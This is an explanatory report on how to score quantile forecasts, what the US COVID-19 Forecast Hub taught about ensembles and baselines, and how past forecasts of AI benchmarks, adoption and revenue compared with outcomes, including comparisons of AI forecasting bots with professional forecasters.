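For the 75% quantile, the penalty is 1.5 for each point the outcome is above the answer and 0.5 for each point it is below. Raising the answer by one point therefore reduces the penalty by 1.5 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.5 if the outcome is lower. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the expert thinks the outcome has more than a 25% chance of being higher. The best answer is the value the expert thinks has a 25% chance of being exceeded, which is their true 75% quantile.

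The weighted interval score is the average of these losses over all the quantiles. Suppose an expert gave 9%, 18% and 28% for the share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030, and the share turns out to be 35%:

| Quantile | Answer | Distance from outcome | Cost per point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 26 points | 0.5 | 13 |
| 50% | 18% | 17 points | 1 | 17 |
| 75% | 28% | 7 points | 1.5 | 10.5 |

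The losses add up to 40.5, so the score is 13.5. Lower scores are better.

Another way to calculate it starts from ranges. If a central range from l to u has a stated chance α of missing the outcome,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range.

Here α is 0.5, so the interval score is 19 + 4 × 7 = 47. The weighted interval score multiplies this by α/2, adds half of the median's error, and divides by the number of ranges plus one half:

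(0.25 × 47 + 0.5 × 17) / 1.5 = 13.5

The second calculation also shows that about 3.2 of the 13.5 points come from the width of the range and the other 10.3 from forecasting too low.

The score is in the same units as the indicator. An expert who gave only a single number, 18%, would score 17, the size of the error. Quartiles of 17%, 18% and 19% would score 16.7, almost as bad. But if the outcome had been 18%, those narrow quartiles would have scored 0.3 and the wider ones 3.2. A single outcome can easily favor an overconfident expert, so organizers need to average scores over many outcomes.

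The logarithmic score, a common alternative, depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to the exact outcome. It needs a full distribution, so for an expert who gave only quartiles, the score would partly depend on the curve the analyst chose. The two scores can disagree about bad misses. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centered on about 60 with a narrower one centered on about 80, when the outcome is 190. The first is better on the logarithmic score because it gave 190 slightly more probability. The second is better on the weighted interval score, where lower is better, with 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles were closer to the outcome. If these were forecasts of hospital beds, the second would have been more useful, since a hospital preparing for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds instead of 118.

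A score based on three quartiles doesn't test the tails, so organizers who care about extreme outcomes have to score the outer quantiles too.

### How the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub worked

*EpiFlow* (2026) describes the weighted interval score as epidemiologists' de facto standard for evaluating probabilistic forecasts. Much of their experience with it comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. By May 2022 the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*).

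Any team could take part and use any method, but all had to use the same file format. Each row held one forecast value, with seven columns for the forecast date, the outcome and horizon, the target date, the place, the type of forecast, the quantile and the value. Teams could give up to 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for deaths and hospital admissions, and up to seven for cases, which they also forecast for more than 3,000 counties. The hub accepted forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead for deaths, eight weeks for cases and 130 days for hospital admissions.

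Software checked each file's format and dates, but the hub never rejected a forecast because its values looked implausible. Teams had to submit within two days of the forecast date. If they corrected a mistake, the public archive kept both versions, so nobody could improve an old forecast without leaving a record. The archive also kept past versions of the case and death counts, which health departments often revised.

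The hub's staff added two forecasts, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline used the latest observed value as its median for every future week, with a spread based on past weekly changes. A team that couldn't beat it did no better than assuming the latest value would continue. The ensemble combined the teams' forecasts, and for most of the period it used the median of their answers at each quantile.

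In this format, teams gave quantiles for each outcome and date separately, so the archive lacks important information about how they expected cases and deaths, or results in successive weeks, to move together.

### The ensemble against single models

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Because teams skipped different weeks and states, they compared each pair of models only on forecasts that both had made. They averaged the ratios of the models' scores and set the baseline at 1. The ensemble did best with 0.61, or 39% less error than the baseline. Individual models ranged from 0.63 to 3.17.

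The ensemble was less likely than any other model to have the best forecast for a particular state and week, but it was the only model to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. A health department couldn't know in advance which model would be best, so it had good reason to use the ensemble.

Flu forecasts gave the ensemble a smaller advantage. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, evaluated forecasts of hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead. The counts of models in this table include the ensemble and the baseline:

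| | Models better than baseline | Ensemble's rank | Ensemble's relative score | Coverage of its 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid deaths, 2020–21 | 18 of 28 | 1st | 0.61 | 90% |
| Flu admissions, 2021–22 | 6 of 23 | 2nd | 0.82 | 86% |
| Flu admissions, 2022–23 | 12 of 18 | 5th | 0.77 | 81% |

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* evaluated forecasts from 13 teams over ten weeks. The ensemble had good coverage but did not clearly beat the individual models.

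Giving more weight to models with good recent scores has helped only sometimes. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, tested six weighting methods on three flu seasons. At least one method beat the simple median each season, by 3% to 20% for national forecasts and 4% to 13% for state forecasts, but the best method kept changing. A weighted median based on the previous six weeks beat the simple median in the first two seasons and did worse in the third. In 2022–23, two of the weighted means had about three and a half times the simple median's error for national admissions. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the simple median until one weighting method wins consistently. This further supports starting an AI panel with equal weights.

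### Longer horizons and turning points

Errors grew quickly with the horizon. In the evaluation of death forecasts, Cramer and colleagues found that error was about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their average scores at that horizon were 2.9 to 4 times their one-week scores. Much of the increase came from underestimating how far deaths could rise.

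The baseline's average score also worsened, from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four weeks. As a result, 19 models beat it at four weeks but only 11 at one week. So a long-range forecast can be less accurate than a short-range one and still improve more on the baseline.

Case forecasts were much worse than death forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states. The share of outcomes inside the 95% ranges fell below 50% as cases climbed in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In September 2021 the hub shortened its main ensemble's horizon from four weeks to one for cases, and from 28 days to 14 for hospital admissions. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that December.

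Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because reported cases gave weeks of warning, while few signals reliably rose before cases did. Some AI indicators may have similar early signals. Chip orders, for example, should rise before the computing power in use does. It is harder to think of an early signal for the share of work hours assisted by AI.

Most models projected the recent trend forward, so they forecast too low while the numbers were rising and too high once they began to fall. In the ensemble's worst week for flu, its 95% ranges for one week ahead contained the outcome in only 29% of places. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest figure was 15%. Average coverage can therefore be decent even when the failures are concentrated in the weeks when people most need the forecast.

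Turning points matter most, but Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasters only on them could favor models that regularly predict dramatic changes, because the scores would leave out their false alarms. Judging AI experts only on the benchmarks that improved unexpectedly fast would likewise favor those who predict the fastest progress.

### People against models

Most teams in these hubs used computer models, while AI panels consist mainly of people giving their own judgment. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) tested the two approaches against each other. Over 21 weeks, 32 volunteers, about half of them self-described experts, forecast cases and deaths by adjusting a curve on a website. The researchers averaged the volunteers' quantiles and compared the result with an ensemble of the other teams' models.

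In forecasts made two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11% lower than the model ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths. When cases in Germany peaked in November 2020, the crowd adapted fastest, possibly because people knew about the new partial lockdown. Deaths depend largely on earlier cases, and a model can estimate the delay between the two better than people can.

The crowd's ranges for cases were far too narrow. The 90% ranges contained the outcome 55% of the time two weeks ahead and only 38% of the time four weeks ahead. The volunteers hardly widened their ranges for later weeks. Averaging their quantiles probably made this worse. Even so, the crowd's central forecasts for cases were good enough to give it the better score.

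The crowd was small, with a median of six people per forecast. Most volunteers dropped out after one round, and the only two who took part every week were authors of the study. A hub for AI forecasts that relies on unpaid experts should expect similar dropout.

A follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, compared direct forecasts of cases and deaths with forecasts calculated from a rate. People estimated how many others each infected person would infect, and a model converted their answers into cases and deaths. The calculated forecasts did about as well as the direct ones for cases and worse for deaths. This modestly supports asking experts for a rate and calculating the level from it, at least when the calculation is simple.

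### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

The weighted interval score measures absolute distance, so large values dominate the average. Suppose METR's time horizon turns out to be 4 hours on one date and 40 hours on a later one. Two experts each gave a single number for both dates, so their scores are just their errors:

| | Forecast for first date | Forecast for second date | Average error in hours | Average error in natural logarithms |
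|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2 hours | 36 hours | 3 | 0.40 |
| Expert B | 4 hours | 32 hours | 4 | 0.11 |

Expert A scores better when errors are measured in hours, even though A's forecast for the first date was off by a factor of two. The logarithmic scale counts only the ratio of forecast to outcome, so Expert B scores better there.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the error on a logarithmic scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast, so the scale suits quantities that grow by multiplication. On an ordinary scale, underestimating the growth rate produces a smaller error than overestimating it by the same amount. If the outcome is 10 hours, forecasts of 5 and 20 hours miss by 5 and 10 hours, but their errors are equal on a logarithmic scale.

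Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European hub and found that the rankings changed considerably, although the ensemble stayed first. Overshooting after a peak hurt the models' scores most on the ordinary scale, while missing the start of a rise, when the numbers were still small, hurt them more on the logarithmic scale. The choice of scale mattered less in both of the flu seasons that Mathis and colleagues studied, where the same five models led on either scale.

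Analysts have to take logarithms of the forecasts and the outcome before scoring. Taking the logarithm of the score instead makes it improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, forecasters scored best by making their distributions about 10% too narrow. Values near zero are also a problem, because a small absolute error becomes a large relative one.

### What carries over to AI indicators

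A common format, a baseline, a public archive and several horizons would all work for AI forecasts too. Comparing a LEAP forecast with one from the AI Digest survey or a forecasting site now means reconciling different dates, quantiles and definitions by hand. An archive would also let researchers test methods invented after the forecasts were made. For example, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes a test of AI-written models on past rounds of the CDC's hub for Covid hospital admissions.

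AI forecasts would have far fewer outcomes to score than Covid forecasts did. Each model of Covid deaths could be scored on about 17,000 combinations of week, place and horizon. Six AI indicators published quarterly for one country would give 24 outcomes a year at each horizon. Suppose one expert has a 60% chance of coming closer than another on any question. Over 24 independent questions, the better expert would still lose more often than they win about 11% of the time. The real risk of ranking the two wrongly is higher, because one surge in AI progress would affect several indicators together.

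AI indicators also have less stable definitions than epidemic ones. A benchmark stops being informative once models have mastered it, while deaths remained worth counting throughout the pandemic. Epidemic data had problems too, and Lopez and colleagues note that the definition of a reported Covid case varied between states and over time. Revisions like those to the work-hours estimate can also change which forecasters were right, so organizers should choose in advance which version to score against, such as the figure available six months after the target date.

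### When no score will arrive in time

Epidemic hubs mostly avoided long horizons. According to *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, most of the longer projections in the US hub went up to eight weeks and only a few up to 20. AI planners need forecasts for 2030 or 2040, so they have to judge experts before the outcomes are known. They can use several substitutes for a score, but all are weaker.

The simplest approach, trusting people who forecast well over short periods, may be unreliable for long-range forecasts. In the German and Polish study, a model that calculated deaths from earlier cases did slightly better than the crowd two weeks ahead, but the crowd did better at three and four weeks. If the ranking can change within a month, a good record over one year is weak evidence of who will forecast 2040 well.

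Organizers can also ask for intermediate dates. An expert who gives forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 can be scored on the first fairly soon. If the 2027 outcome is far outside the expert's range, the later forecasts need a new justification, especially if the expert had said that the outcomes at those dates were closely linked.

Revisions also help show how well an expert uses new evidence. An expert who uses all the available evidence can't know whether the next piece of news will raise or lower their probability. Suppose an expert's probability that AI will assist more than 18% of work hours in 2030 rises from 30% to 40%, 50% and then 60% over four surveys. On one question, this may just reflect a run of surprising news. But if an expert's probabilities keep drifting the same way on many unrelated questions, the expert is probably reacting too slowly. This check can't identify good forecasters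 by itself, since the probabilities of someone who ignores all news never drift.

Finally, organizers can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to work hard on questions about the distant future, and organizers can pay them without waiting for the outcome. But if the whole field expects too little growth, the people whose answers repeat that mistake will win. Readers may also misread these answers as probabilities of the event itself, as happened with LEAP's scenario question.

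### A minimal hub for AI indicators

A small hub could start with five or six indicators, such as AI-assisted work hours, daily use of AI at work, AI company revenue, METR's time horizon and AI's share of electricity use. Each row of its file would hold one number, as in the US hub:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecast date | 15 January 2027 |
| Forecaster's code | E041 |
| Indicator and version of its definition | Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, version 1 |
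| Latest value shown to the forecaster | 6.3%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Target date | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Quantile | 75% |
| Value | 12% |

Every quarter, forecasters would submit forecasts for one quarter, one year, two years and five years ahead. Five quantiles (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%) would cover the tails without asking people for 23 numbers. Experts, statistical models and AI systems could all take part, with the type of forecaster recorded separately.

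The hub would need two baselines, one assuming no change and one assuming continued growth, because a no-change forecast is too easy to beat when an indicator is growing steadily. Even for hospital admissions in England, *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* found that assuming no change was rarely better than including at least a trend. For work hours at the end of 2027, no change gives 6.3%, while continued growth of 30% a year gives about 9.3%. If an expert forecasts 8% and the outcome is 9%, the expert beats the no-change baseline but loses to the growth baseline. The spread around each baseline should come from the errors that the same rule would have made in the past. These estimates of spread will be rough at first because most AI series are short.

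The main forecast could be the median of the forecasters' answers at each quantile, and planners could also get a pooled distribution. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* cites advice that a hub needs at least four validated models for robust performance, so a small group of forecasters would be enough to start.

Shares could be scored in percentage points, and quantities with no upper limit on a logarithmic scale. Analysts should compare each forecaster with the baselines separately for every indicator and horizon before averaging, because errors in different units can't be added together. Bosse and colleagues note that dividing by a baseline's score is not strictly proper, but it is established practice and causes few problems. Pairwise comparisons would account for experts who skip questions.

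In the US hub's first month, its staff collected forecasts that teams had already published and converted them to the common format. An AI hub could do the same with LEAP's published forecasts and those on public forecasting sites, keeping their original dates, so it would have some scores as soon as it opened. New forecasts submitted in January 2027 would get their one-year scores in 2028 and their five-year scores in 2032.

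## How forecasts of AI indicators have compared with outcomes

Several sets of AI forecasts are already old enough to check. The earliest large one comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of its questions had known answers by mid-2025. The AI Digest survey for 2025 and the first rounds of LEAP are more recent:

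| | Respondents | When they answered | Form of the AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 169 superforecasters and specialists | June to October 2022 | Benchmark scores on fixed dates, and the year of one event |
| AI Digest survey | 421 volunteers | Around the start of 2025 | Levels at the end of 2025, with optional 80% ranges |
| LEAP | 339 experts in the first three rounds, plus superforecasters and the public | Since June 2025 | Mostly quartiles for several dates |

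The AI Digest's volunteers came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they weren't typical experts. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some experience in AI, but four fifths of that group had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

### Benchmark scores

In the tournament, both groups expected too little from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened:

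| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these percentages are the chances of doing at least that well, they should average about 50% over many questions. The specialists averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The 43.5% for QuALITY, however, is close enough to 50% that it is hardly a mistake.

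Specialists and superforecasters were both far too optimistic about carbon capture and green hydrogen, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of their answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the formula. The formula had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly or unlikely events.

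The AI Digest's respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, and their median benchmark forecasts were much closer. The starting values in this table are the ones after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024:

| | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
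| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the earlier answers was about 30% too low and the median of the later ones about 10% too high, so the errors largely cancelled out. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, but Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, measured o3 at about 19%.

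Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, where they were too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because skill at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, partly because respondents expected companies to train their models specifically for that test. That reasoning was sound, and Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%.

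Some of the outcomes are uncertain too. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks and comes from a model that may not have been the best available. OSWorld's organizers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. That revision increased the median forecast's error by about six points.

LEAP's experts looked further ahead, and AI has already passed some of their median forecasts for 2030:

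| | Median expert's forecast | Value reached |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming) | 14% in 2026, 33% in 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon, 80% success | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI | 4% at the end of 2025, 18% in 2030 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

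The values for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and work hours come from Todd's October 2026 review. Murphy and colleagues calculate that 23% of experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% on FrontierMath for 2030, so the result did not surprise all of them. The public's median was 50%, even further off than the experts'.

The programming forecasts went out of date fastest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025, matching the median forecast for 2030. But a reader commented on the institute's post that the test set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck can easily raise the result, because a model able to solve a quarter of such problems would solve at least five of 15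 about 31% of the time, and LEAP's question counts the best score by any model. Luck is a less convincing explanation for a score of 53%, which would be eight of 15.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who closely follows METR's 50% time horizon predicted it in mid-January and found by early March that the prediction was clearly too low.

### Adoption, revenue and opinion

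Forecasts about AI's use and effects have been both too high and too low. LEAP's median forecast for the share of work hours involving AI at the end of 2025 was 4%. The outcome was 5.7%, above the median but within the typical expert's middle range of 2.5% to 6%. This result is hard to interpret because the 2% baseline was outdated. Anyone who started from that baseline and answered 4% expected the share to double, but the revised estimates rose by only 39%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. So these experts may have expected too much growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

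The AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI company revenue by about half but overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast for public concern was 2%, more than three times the outcome, which was the largest miss in the table as a ratio but a small one in percentage points. Some people who answered above 5% had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that others picked a small round number.

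Later revenue forecasts were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

There is too little evidence to conclude that experts underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how much people will care. Only one question covered public opinion, and it went to a group unusually worried about AI. The groups and forecast horizons also differed. Bullish respondents forecasting a year ahead were about right on benchmarks, while a broader panel forecasting several years ahead was far too low. Epoch AI has a simpler explanation for the mixed results outside benchmarks: forecasters had less high-quality data to extrapolate from. If so, better statistics on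 adoption and opinion would improve forecasts of both.

### How good the ranges were

Most of these comparisons use median forecasts. They don't show whether the experts' ranges were too narrow, because a median can be far from the outcome even when the expert's range was reasonable.

The AI Digest survey is the main exception. On average across its seven numerical questions, 77% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome, or 80% excluding the revenue question. That is far better than the 36% for finance executives forecasting the stock market. However, only about a third to two fifths of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful respondents. Seven outcomes is also a small sample, even with many respondents.

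Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, has published a check of his own ranges:

| | Todd's median | Latest value in his review | Inside his range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% | No |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% | No |
| METR's time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours (range about 5 to 9) | Past 3 hours in April | On track |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 12% in 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Yes, for 2025 |
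| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion in July (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Yes, by his estimate |

Todd counts three of his five forecasts as inside his ranges and the other two as much too low. If his ranges were middle 50% ranges like those LEAP collects, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. But three of the five final values weren't known when he wrote, and he thinks his revenue forecast may turn out too high.

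Besides the two mistakes about trends described earlier, Todd says he gave too little weight to further acceleration. He also expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having original insights. He therefore gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by December 2027. By October 2026, he thought AI seemed to have solved one the month before.

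The Forecasting Research Institute appears not to have published a formal accuracy report on LEAP yet. Such a report could start with the experts' quartiles for the end of 2025. Newer rounds will be harder to score. In the tenth, from June and July 2026, most questions asked for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. At most one of those forecasts can be compared with an outcome. The round also included a question that can be scored sooner, about how much US chatbot users would need to be paid to give up AI for a month in 2026. The median forecast was about $450.

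### Few independent outcomes

These misses may all come from a few surprises. Based on the probabilities superforecasters gave in 2022 for four results, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 if they were unrelated. If one cause drove them all, the chance could be as high as one in 43 (2.3%). The higher figure is probably closer, because a general improvement in AI's reasoning would raise scores in mathematics, exams and reading together. FrontierMath also appears in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP, so the same progress counts twice.

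Organizers often choose benchmarks because models have started to improve on them, and companies then work to raise those scores. Surveys are less likely to include tests on which AI has made no progress for years, and forecasts for those tests might have turned out too high. Organizers also drop some questions before anyone can score them. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which asked about scores before September 2026, they annulled the part on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

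Top human and AI forecasters have nonetheless underestimated AI progress every year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Alexander adds that some experts don't think this needs explaining. They may be right, since a run of fast progress would make many reasonable forecasts too low at once. But experts have had several years to adjust, so it would be sensible to show them their past errors before they answer again.

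### Level questions and date questions

None of these records tests level questions against date questions on the same subject. LEAP's pair about METR's time horizon, discussed earlier, comes closest.

The 2022 tournament asked both when AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and how high it would score on the MATH benchmark. Specialists and superforecasters did worse on the date question. Superforecasters gave the eventual Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, compared with 9.3% for the eventual MATH score. But winning a gold medal is a different and harder achievement, so the form of the question may have had nothing to do with the gap.

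Forecasts of when AI will solve a famous open problem give another rough comparison. Todd reports that the AI researchers in ESPAI's December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The LEAP answer looks better now, but it came later, came from different people, and counted substantial help as well as full solutions.

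The error in a level forecast can also be measured by how early or late AI reached the forecast level. FrontierMath scores passed LEAP's median forecast for 2030 more than four years early, and LiveCodeBench Pro scores passed theirs about five years early. Nobody asked the same experts when AI would reach those scores, so we can't tell whether their date forecasts would have been more accurate. Organizers could test this by randomly assigning half of a panel to forecast the level and the other half to forecast the date, using a threshold that AI is likely to reach within two years.

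Accurate forecasts of AI indicators are also little help in judging whose long-range dates to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than the rest. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, on a naive reading, the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts means AI is on course for the respondents' median date of 2030. Epoch AI points out that someone could expect the same scores but a much later date because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards that goal.

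### How well AI systems forecast numbers

AI systems that search for news and then make forecasts have improved quickly. The forecasting site Metaculus compares the ten best of these "bots" with ten professional human forecasters. In Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the two teams answered 99 of the same questions in the spring of 2026. A positive score means the bots did better:

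| | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numerical questions | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| All questions | −20.0 | −1.25 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The spring result for numerical questions comes from only 21 questions, and Metaculus advises against giving it much weight. Metaculus also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots aren't penalized for their very worst answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the overall gap had shrunk to −0.26, too small to show that either team was better.

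ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes many questions built from economic data and other time series. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that 17 AI entries ranked above superforecasters on these questions in preliminary results. AI has an advantage here because it can look up a lot of data and calculate how often similar changes happened before. The institute planned to add questions about quantiles in the fall of 2026, which would be a more direct test for surveys like LEAP.

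The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares constantly improving AI systems with one old measurement of human performance. ForecastBench also takes questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that, as of August 2026, no entrant had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters.

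Live competitions don't rely on an old human baseline, and they don't use questions whose answers are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that in tests on such questions, information about the outcome can leak into what the AI system reads. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August 2026.

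### Using AI forecasts beside experts' forecasts

An AI system can update every forecast each week, whereas Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system could also estimate the links between all 45 pairs of ten indicators, which would exhaust a human panel. But estimating those links means answering conditional questions, and AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved since then but still trail the best superforecasters.

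AI systems may also make the same mistakes as the experts. They draw on the same news, and probably on LEAP's published medians too, so their agreement with the panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. Combining more systems doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best.

Organizers could ask a few strong AI systems the same questions as the experts, with the same baselines and quantiles, and publish the AI forecasts separately. Experts who see these forecasts only after giving their own first answers can use any evidence they missed without anchoring on the numbers. In a pooled distribution, several systems built on the same model should count as one forecaster.

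AI systems could also help organizers test a survey before it opens. An organizer could ask one copy of a system the level question about an indicator, ask another copy the date question, and check whether the answers are consistent. A conflict might reveal an ambiguous definition or a wrong baseline. This test wouldn't show how people will react to the wording, so the organizer would still need to try both questions on a small group of experts.
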